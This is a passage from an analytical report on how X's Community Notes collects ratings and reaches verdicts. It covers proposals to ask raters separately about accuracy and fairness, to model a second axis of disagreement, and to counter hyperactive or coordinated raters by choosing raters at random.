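X already collects some information about why raters like or dislike a note. *COMMUNITYNOTES* lists the 18 reasons found in X's data, not counting "other". The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Reasons for Helpful | Reasons for Not Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and evidence | Good sources | Incorrect; sources missing or unreliable; irrelevant sources |
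| Relevance and completeness | Addresses the claim; important context; unique context; informative | Missing key points; off topic; note not needed |
| Wording | Clear; unbiased language; empathetic | Hard to understand; argumentative or biased; opinion or speculation; spam, harassment or abuse |

Raters can call a note incorrect, but the favourable reasons they can choose from don't include accuracy. "Good sources" comes closest. Someone who thinks a note is true but unnecessary can tick "note not needed", but X can't distinguish that person from someone who ticked it without checking the facts.

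For notes that reached a verdict, raters chose "Incorrect" less often than they said a note was unnecessary, left out key points or contained opinion. That sample has no deadlocked notes, though, and partisans may give different reasons when they block a correction.

*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared these reasons with how hard each post's claim seemed to fact-check. On harder claims, raters were slightly more likely to say that a note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect, biased or badly sourced. A separate question about accuracy would distinguish incomplete notes from false ones, which a single rating does not do.

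### Why good tags can't rescue a note

The note intercept is calculated without the reasons raters give for their ratings. Those reasons matter only in later checks, such as the higher bar for notes with a surprising number of "Incorrect" tags.

Another of these checks is the diligence score, which *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2024) describes as a way to evaluate accuracy and sourcing. X fits a separate model for this score after fitting the main models and before deciding each note's status. Signs of poor diligence can disqualify a note from Helpful status, but a good result doesn't raise the note's intercept.

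In the last step of X's procedure, as *COMMUNITYNOTES* reconstructs it, X looks for two reasons that explain the note's status. If it can't find two, the note goes back to Needs More Ratings. A note therefore needs enough matching favourable reasons to keep Helpful status, but no number of them can make up for a low intercept.

Poynter (2025) overlooked the tags and the diligence score when it complained that Community Notes has "no measure of accuracy or quality". But neither the tags nor the score can get a note published when one side rejects it.

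An early version of Twitter's Birdwatch form asked raters whether they agreed with a note's conclusion as well as whether it was helpful. X's public data still has "agree" and "disagree" fields, but both are zero in a rating from 31 December 2024 reproduced in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), although the rater marked the note Helpful.

### The forms on other platforms

None of X's main imitators is known to ask contributors separately whether a note is accurate. Meta makes contributors rate a note "helpful" or "not helpful", then lets them give reasons such as relevance, clarity and neutral language. Every note on Meta must link to a source that supports it.

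YouTube's pilot has outside evaluators choose from three answers when rating a note and asks them why, according to YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*. Google's *Write notes on videos* says these evaluators also assess YouTube's search results. On TikTok, raters choose between "Helpful" and "Not helpful", according to Indicator's *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to*. Presser (2025), in *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*, likewise describes a test of helpfulness, in which contributors with different opinions must agree that a footnote is helpful.

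| Platform | Who rates | Main choice | Reasons mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Contributors | Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful | Accuracy, sources, relevance, wording |
| Meta | Contributors | Helpful or not helpful | Relevance, clarity, neutral language and others |
| YouTube (pilot) | Outside evaluators | Helpful, somewhat helpful or unhelpful | Quality of sources, clear and neutral writing |
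| TikTok | Contributors | Helpful or not helpful | None |

When Meta finds nearly identical posts, it also asks contributors whether a note should appear on those posts, and copies the note only if enough contributors agree. Contributors can therefore answer two questions about one note, each with its own effect on what appears.

### Whether helpful notes are already accurate

A separate question about accuracy would be unnecessary if helpfulness ratings already picked out the accurate notes. X's *Introduction* to the programme says that professional reviewers rated most notes in the pilot highly for accuracy and rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate.

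The best-known independent evidence is a medical review published in JAMA in 2024. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. They assessed a random sample of 205 notes on Covid-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022 and found about 97% accurate.

This is good evidence that the bridging rule kept false vaccine notes away from readers. But the sample came from notes that X had published, so it can't show how many accurate notes X withheld. Unpublished notes are far more numerous. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that only 9.4% of notes have Helpful status.

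We can infer little about the suppression rate from the 97% figure, as a rough calculation shows. Of 1,000 proposed notes, X would publish 94, and about 91 of those would be accurate if the Covid-19 result held for every subject. The table shows the suppression rate under different guesses about the other 906.

| Share of unpublished notes that are accurate | Accurate notes withheld | Share of all accurate notes withheld |
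|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 50% |
| 25% | 227 | 71% |
| 50% | 453 | 83% |

X could withhold most accurate notes even if nearly all the notes it publishes are accurate. CCDH also checked unpublished notes on heavily rated election posts and found that accurate corrections usually weren't displayed.

Raters do take evidence into account when judging helpfulness. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, found that the odds of raters finding a note helpful were 2.70 times as high if it linked to an external source. For a note with a 30% chance of being found helpful without a link, that corresponds to about a 54% chance with one. The comparison is observational, and people who add links may also write better notes.

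Links to left-leaning biased sources also lowered perceived helpfulness by 3.80% on average, compared with 1.54% for right-leaning sources with the same level of bias. If left-leaning outlets do more to debunk a false claim from the right, notes that cite them lose more perceived helpfulness, even when the cited article is correct. Both effects are small compared with the benefit of having a link at all, so a writer who can find only a partisan source is probably still better off citing it, though an official record would avoid the problem.

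### Three rules that use two scores

A platform with separate answers would have to decide which of them need agreement from both sides. There are three main options:

1. **Agreement on everything.** A note must clear the threshold for accuracy and again for helpfulness. This would stop some popular but false notes. It can't rescue a correction, because it adds a condition to the present rule.
2. **Agreement on accuracy only.** Both sides must accept that the note is true, but one side may still call it unhelpful. This would rescue a correction whose opponents concede the facts. It would also publish true notes that are irrelevant or insulting, unless the platform screened them out.
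3. **Agreement on relevance and fairness only.** Both sides must accept that the note answers the post's claim and does so in fair language. Someone or something else decides whether it is true.

Only the relevance-and-fairness rule could publish an accurate note that one side believes to be false. It would still serve part of bridging's purpose, because neither side could use notes to insult the other or change the subject. But readers could no longer conclude from a note's publication that people who usually disagree had endorsed the correction itself.

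The platform would then need a way to judge accuracy. It could check a note against public records when a suitable one exists. Raters who have judged settled claims accurately could cover more subjects, though someone would have to choose those claims.

Using a separate model to judge accuracy is the cheapest option, but also the least reliable if the model learns from existing tags. *COMMUNITYNOTES* trained language models to predict raters' verdicts and reasons from the text of a post and its note. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one of the better models scored 0.896 for predicting whether an English note was helpful, but 0.345 for predicting the "Incorrect" tag. The tag is harder to learn because it is fairly rare, and accuracy often depends on facts that are in neither the post nor the note. Even a perfect score would only show that the model had learned to imitate raters. A model that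 read the cited sources would be more useful, but it would need its own audits.

### The relevance-and-fairness rule in Los Angeles

The table applies the third rule to four possible notes on the Pratt rumour, using invented ratings. As in the earlier two-camp example, one camp approves each note unanimously, so at least 80% of the other camp must approve it too, here on both questions.

| Possible note | Other camp says it answers the claim | Other camp says it is fair | County records support it? | Published? |
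|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt gained 21,870 votes. A news feed showed the new votes in two steps, a minute apart. | 90% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Only an idiot would believe this. Pratt gained 21,870 votes. | 85% | 20% | Yes | No |
| The county has until 3 July to submit its results. | 30% | 90% | Yes | No |
| The count shows Pratt got nothing. The odds of that are 1 in trillions. | 85% | 80% | No | No |

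The last note resembles a real one described in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, which found that one of the eight notes defending the rumour gave odds of "1 in trillions". Liberal raters might well agree that such a note answers the claim politely, so the records check has to reject it.

X would also have to set new thresholds, because people are probably readier to call a note relevant than helpful. If the average answer to the relevance question were 0.65, even a note that everyone called relevant would have an intercept of only 0.35, so no note could reach the current threshold of 0.40.

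A bigger difficulty is that raters who want to block a note can call it unfair. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 raters in the second camp marked an accurate correction Helpful and 70 marked it Not Helpful. For 80% of that camp to rate the note as fair, at least 50 of those 70 would have to say it was fairly worded despite marking it Not Helpful. If raters gave the same answer to every question, the note's fairness intercept would be 0.15, the same as its helpfulness intercept.

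Organised groups would quickly adapt to the new questions. Columbia Journalism Review found accounts asking their followers to rate notes as unhelpful, and those accounts could just as easily ask them to tick "unfair". Putting the questions only to randomly chosen contributors would make this harder, but it would also produce fewer ratings.

An accuracy question would also make rating more work, because raters would need to open the source to answer it properly. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues summarise research finding that claims that take more effort to check are already less likely to receive ratings. Making the question compulsory could worsen this shortage of ratings. A "not sure" option would at least discourage guessing.

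### Whether people are less partisan about accuracy

Asking the two questions separately helps only if partisans will rate a note as accurate or fair even when they wouldn't call it helpful. Martel (2024) credits 2022 research by Allen, Martel and Rand with finding that partisans prefer fact-checks from their own side, but this preference doesn't show whether they would do so. A Republican who rates a Democrat's note as poor might think it is false, or might accept it but dislike its source, and a single quality rating doesn't show which.

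Research on news headlines offers some evidence that it matters which question people are asked. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) asked some Americans whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would share them.

| Difference in positive answers | Asked about accuracy | Asked about sharing |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines compared with false ones | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
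| Headlines that suited the person's politics compared with those that didn't | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

People were about half as partisan when judging accuracy as when deciding what to share. Rating a note Helpful resembles both tasks, since it is partly a judgement of quality and partly a decision about what others will see. The same researchers sent a message asking Twitter users to judge the accuracy of one nonpolitical headline, and the users then shared links to somewhat better news sources. An accuracy question might therefore improve the helpfulness ratings too, especially if it came first.

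Paying people to be accurate reduces the partisan gap further. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) paid participants for correctly judging political headlines. This cut partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to believe true news that suited the other party. People need a similar willingness to accept a correction of their own side. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

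*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) had similarly found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Some partisans evidently know, or suspect, that the answers they give without payment are wrong.

The effects may still be too small to end a deadlock. In the two-camp example, approval of the accurate note differs by 70 points between the camps. If asking about accuracy reduced this gap in the same proportion as in the headline experiment, the second camp's approval would rise from 30% to about 63%. If payments then cut the remaining gap by 30%, approval would reach about 74%. The note's intercept would be 0.37, just below the threshold even under the rule that requires agreement on accuracy alone. Applying results about headlines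 to notes is speculative, and volunteer note raters may be more committed than survey participants.

Payments would also be hard to reproduce on X. The researchers knew which headlines were true, but a platform can tell whether a claim is true only if someone later settles the question.

No published study appears to compare the same people's accuracy and helpfulness ratings of the same notes, but two experiments came close. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), participants scored notes for helpfulness and, separately, for favouritism. They had seven minutes for ten notes, or 42 seconds each, so answering two questions need not take long. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited by Overt Political Signalling* (2026) had participants assess context, fairness, relevance,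 readability and sources before giving an overall score. Both experiments recorded participants' partisanship, but neither had participants judge whether the notes were true.

Researchers could use data X has already released to check how often early Birdwatch raters called a note unhelpful while agreeing with its conclusion, and whether they did so for notes correcting their own side. For Los Angeles, researchers could look at the reasons conservative raters ticked when they marked the 51 accurate notes Not Helpful. If most chose "note not needed" or "argumentative or biased", a separate accuracy question might have shown that they agreed with the count. If most chose "Incorrect", they were disputing the count, and X could have published the notes only under a rule that didn't rely on those raters to judge accuracy.

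## Modelling more kinds of disagreement and choosing who rates

A conservative who marked one of the Los Angeles notes "Incorrect" might have been defending a candidate or might have distrusted election officials of any party. X's model places raters along a single dimension, so it cannot distinguish these motives. The conservatives who rated those notes may also have been more hostile to them than conservatives in general, because most raters choose which notes to rate. A platform could add a second dimension of disagreement to the model, or control whose ratings the model receives.

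### Evidence for a second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line, or axis, is enough. They took the data X released on 14 June 2026 and fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, which 1.07 million people had given to 2.33 million notes. Their version gives every rater and every note two viewpoint factors:

predicted rating = global mean + rater generosity + note intercept + (rater factor 1 × note factor 1) + (rater factor 2 × note factor 2)

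The first axis runs between left and right, and active raters form two camps on it. They spread out continuously along the second axis. Notes about Ukraine and Covid-19 lie furthest from its centre, while notes about cryptocurrency and immigration lie close to it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics.

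A model with more numbers to adjust always fits its training data better, so they tested each version on ratings that had not been used to train it. X had replaced the June file by then, so they used 55.7 million ratings from a July release.

| Axes in the model | Prediction error on unseen ratings | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | – |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.001 |

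The second axis cut the error by 6%, and the third by only 0.3%. When the researchers shuffled the ratings, two axes predicted no better than none.

The second axis might still have reflected a note's subject, or how contentious it was, rather than anything about the raters. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the two-axis model without the notes they had identified as being about Covid-19 or Ukraine, then fixed each rater's position. They used half the ratings on Covid-19 notes to place those notes, and predicted the other half. The error was 0.384 with no axes, 0.335 with one and 0.271 with two. For Ukraine notes, it was 0.383, 0.352 and 0.282. People's ratings on other subjects therefore helped predict how they would rate these notes, and adding the second axis reduced the error more than adding the first.

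This is strong evidence that raters disagree in at least two ways, but much weaker evidence that the second way is about institutions. The second axis in the Covid-19 and Ukraine test correlated only weakly (0.26) with the second axis in the main analysis, and just as weakly with the political axis. Part of the second axis may reflect region or language. The study also didn't measure trust directly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) could provide such a measure. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, the preprint of their 13-country study, scored X users for hostility to elites using the politicians they followed and an expert survey of parties.

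### Notes that divide people over institutions

Andreou and Sirivianos then asked what happens to notes that barely divide left from right but do divide raters on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, they took the 20% that were least politically divisive and sorted them into five groups by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the closest group and 11.7% of those in the furthest.

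When notes with fewer than 100 ratings are included, the fall is from 45.8% to 2.7%. Part of that larger gap is due to a shortage of ratings, since notes far out on the second axis averaged 58 ratings and those near its centre averaged 118. The 100-rating minimum removes most of this problem. But nobody checked the notes for accuracy, and some may have deserved to stay unpublished.

Under X's present rule, adding a second axis to the model would still leave these notes unpublished. In the study, the average note intercept fell from the closest fifth of the politically mild notes to the furthest in both fits, from 0.79 to 0.58 with one axis and from 0.80 to 0.56 with two. (These values are on the refit's own scale, so X's threshold of 0.40 doesn't apply to them.)

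For example, suppose raters fall into four equal groups: trusting and distrustful people on the left, and the same on the right. All the trusting raters and 30% of the distrustful ones mark a vaccine note Helpful. The average rating is 0.65, so with a baseline of 0.5 the note intercept is 0.15. A one-axis model represents this as a mediocre note that left and right rate alike. A two-axis model also captures the split between trusting and distrustful raters, but the average and the intercept stay the same.

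### Rules that would use the second axis

The second axis matters only if the platform writes a rule that uses it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a bridging score as the lower of two groups' approval rates. To write such a rule, a platform could calculate this score once for left and right and again for trusting and distrustful raters, then decide which scores have to be high.

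The table applies three such rules to invented notes, with 60% as the required score. The first is the vaccine note above. The second is a partisan note liked by everyone on the left and 30% of people on the right. The third resembles an accurate correction of an election rumour, and distrustful people on the right reject it most strongly.

| Note | Left | Right | Trusting | Distrustful | Agreement on both axes | Agreement on either axis | Agreement between left and right only |
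|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine note | 65% | 65% | 100% | 30% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partisan note | 100% | 30% | 65% | 65% | No | Yes | No |
| Election note | 90% | 30% | 75% | 45% | No | No | No |

Andreou and Sirivianos point out that requiring agreement on both axes is stricter than X's current rule and requiring it on either is looser, and they leave the choice open. The either-axis rule looks dangerous because it would publish many notes that split left from right, as long as trusting and distrustful people rated them alike. X currently publishes almost none of those notes. Some would be accurate corrections that one party rejects, but others would be attacks on that party.

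Requiring agreement only between left and right is easier to defend because it keeps the protection against partisan attacks. It would help when the people who share most of the false claims are united by distrust rather than by party, as may be true of some health rumours. But it works by removing the distrustful group's power to block a note, and that group could ask why its objections count for less than a party's.

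None of these rules helps much with notes on elections. Notes on elections, immigration and guns varied almost entirely along the political axis, so for a claim about a vote count, the second axis adds little information to the first. Notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza varied about equally along both axes.

### The cost of extra axes

X's documentation says the model has one axis "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking noise for a pattern) and that X expects to add more as the data grow (quoted in Andreou and Sirivianos). *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026), which has several co-authors from X, also says that X keeps one axis "for practical reasons".

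Noise is a danger for the rule that requires agreement on both axes. Suppose 80% of each of the four groups would like a certain note, and five people from each group rate it. Left and right then have ten raters each, as do trusting and distrustful people. The note would fall below 60% on the left or the right by chance about 6% of the time. If it must also reach 60% among trusting and distrustful raters, it would fail about 10% of the time. Real ratings are rarely so evenly spread, and Miller and colleagues found that over half of notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings in total.

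The prediction test doesn't resolve this objection. It withheld individual ratings, not whole notes, so the model had been fitted to other ratings of every note it was tested on, whereas a note in its first hours has very few ratings. Extra axes can also look important when they aren't. On the shuffled ratings, the second axis accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions even though it had no predictive value.

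A platform could limit the risk by using the second axis only after a note has, say, 100 ratings. The gap between 71.5% and 11.7% comes from notes with at least that many ratings, so the rule would still cover many of them, though often too late to counter a fast-spreading rumour.

### Who turns up to rate

More axes would describe the raters better but would not change who rates. X lets contributors choose which notes to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 184 million ratings given by about 1.3 million people up to December 2025. Roughly 20% of raters had given 80% of the ratings, and they repeatedly rated notes on the same authors' posts more than chance would explain.

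Nudo and colleagues estimated raters' politics from how they rated notes on posts by known Democrats and Republicans. Approving a note that called a Democrat's post misleading moved a rater towards the Republican end of the scale, and approving one against a Republican moved them towards the Democratic end. The most active tenth of raters were the most sharply divided, and leaned Republican overall. The scale is flawed when misinformation is one-sided, because someone who judged every note correctly would appear to lean Democratic if more of the accurate notes corrected Republicans. That flaw can't easily explain why the most active raters leaned Republican.

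The researchers then removed the most active raters and reran X's algorithm. Without the ten most active, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost Helpful status, and 7,768 notes lost Not Helpful status. That is a lot of influence for ten people, but some notes may have lost their status simply because they had fewer ratings. Removing an equal number of ratings at random would show how many.

Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each person's activity or giving hyperactive raters less weight. Unlike weighting by rater quality, a cap doesn't depend on how people vote. It would make outcomes depend less on a few individuals but, judging by the 4,587 lost notes, it could also remove support that good corrections need.

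Some small communities have the opposite problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for the median note overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was slightly above the overall rate, and Hindi was the only one of ten language groups still below it. They recommend recruiting raters in these languages, and advise against lowering the threshold because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble where there are few raters.

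They also warn against recruiting contributors only to increase their number. Most people write notes that suit their own side (71.2% of notes fell in the author's political camp), so new contributors who resemble the existing ones would add to the imbalance.

### What happens after a note appears

The pool of raters also changes when a note becomes visible. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post that reached Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it had lost Helpful status. The journalists found at least twenty other such appeals from the same Telegram channel and one other.

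*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 13,202 (30.2%) of the 43,782 notes X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024 later disappeared. Notes on political posts had about 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts. Notes on left-leaning authors' posts were also more likely to disappear than those on right-leaning authors' posts, so the losses don't fall mainly on corrections to the side that shares more false claims. The data end before X began waiting at least 30 minutes to publish a note, so the present rate may be lower.

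Chuai and colleagues compared raters with each note's writer. In the four hours before and after a note was displayed, 26.5% of ratings came from people who usually rated like the writer and 7.9% from people who usually rated the opposite way. When a note appeared, the number of ratings rose by 39% overall, by 90% for notes that later disappeared and by 17% for notes that stayed up. Similar raters then rated notes more favourably and dissimilar raters rated them less favourably, and both shifts were larger for the notes that disappeared.

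The researchers then reran X's algorithm without the ratings that dissimilar raters gave after notes were displayed. Helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared, which suggests that this small group did much to remove them. The study doesn't report how many notes would have regained their status.

Chuai and colleagues think partisan backlash is a more likely explanation for the dissimilar raters' opposition than bad notes, because the notes that disappeared were still getting more favourable than unfavourable ratings, and because dissimilar raters turned against notes with high-quality sources. The evidence about sources is somewhat persuasive, but the favourable ratings are weaker evidence, since bridging algorithms are designed not to treat majority support as enough. The researchers accept that they can't use their data to separate honest disagreement from bias or coordination.

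Their measure of similarity also needs care, because it gives every rater and note 200 viewpoint factors, or about 4.5 numbers for each rating in the data. That suits their aim of describing past behaviour, but the model probably memorised many of the ratings it was later used to explain, so some people may count as dissimilar partly because they rejected the note in question.

### Asking people at random

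Population-sampled ratings come from contributors whom X asks at random, so they avoid much of this self-selection. X can withhold a note if the people who came across it approve it but the randomly chosen raters don't. This guards against a note that a motivated group has pushed, but it can't help a correction that would otherwise fail, because it only adds a condition that notes must meet.

When a note has many ratings but is deadlocked, a platform could ask a random group of users from each side to rate it. It could then publish the note if both groups approve, regardless of how the self-selected raters had rated it.

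This would correct for cases where the members of a camp who rate are its most hostile ones, which X's model does not do. The model already allows for one camp having more raters than the other, as in the earlier example with 90 raters and 10. The table uses the earlier two-camp example, in which everyone on side A approves an accurate correction of side B.

| Who rates for side B | Approval on side B | Note intercept | Published? |
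|---|---|---|---|
| People who came to the note themselves | 30% | 0.15 | No |
| A random group, if those people were unusually hostile | 85% | 0.43 | Yes |
| A random group, if most of side B rejects the correction | 40% | 0.20 | No |

The groups would have to be fairly large. Suppose the platform requires 80% approval from a random group from side B, but only 60% of side B really approves. A group of ten would still pass the note 17% of the time, and a group of thirty about 2% of the time. X would probably need to ask many more people than it does now, since Laprevotte describes these requests as occasional. Those who answer may also differ from those who ignore the request, and everyone asked has chosen to join the programme.

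Balancing a panel by politics is easier but achieves less. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) collected 54 ratings of each news article, 18 each from liberals, conservatives and others. The study recruited 247 liberals but only 146 conservatives, so the median conservative rated 17 articles and the median liberal 11. Quotas guarantee that each side is present, and in simulations by Truong and colleagues, X's algorithm worked better when raters came from both sides. But the study's participants could rate as many articles as they liked until their group's quota was full. On X, 18 people from one Telegram channel could fill a similar quota by arriving first.

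### Correcting the pool without removing dissent

Random selection and the rerun by Chuai and colleagues would both reduce the influence of hostile raters, and both could bring back an accurate note. Random selection chooses raters regardless of their opinions, so if most of side B objects to a note, most of the group drawn from side B will object too. The rerun drops people because they tend to disagree with the note's writer, but bridging was designed to require those people's approval.

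Leaving out each writer's habitual opponents would probably have raised the scores of the eight false notes in Los Angeles, just as it raised the scores of accurate notes. Choosing raters at random from each side would not have done this unless people on both sides believed the rumour.

A platform that wants a more representative pool of raters should therefore choose its selection method before anyone votes, and apply the same method to notes about either side. Random invitations and caps on activity can meet this standard. Discarding ratings from an organised campaign can also meet it, if the platform identifies campaigns by their coordination and treats those for and against a note the same way.

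Researchers could use the population-sampled ratings to check whether the conservatives X asked to rate the 51 accurate notes rated them more favourably than those who volunteered. If they did, X might have been able to publish a correction within hours by asking a larger random group. If randomly chosen conservatives also rejected the county's count, any fair panel would also have deadlocked, and X could have shown the correction only if it stopped requiring their agreement.
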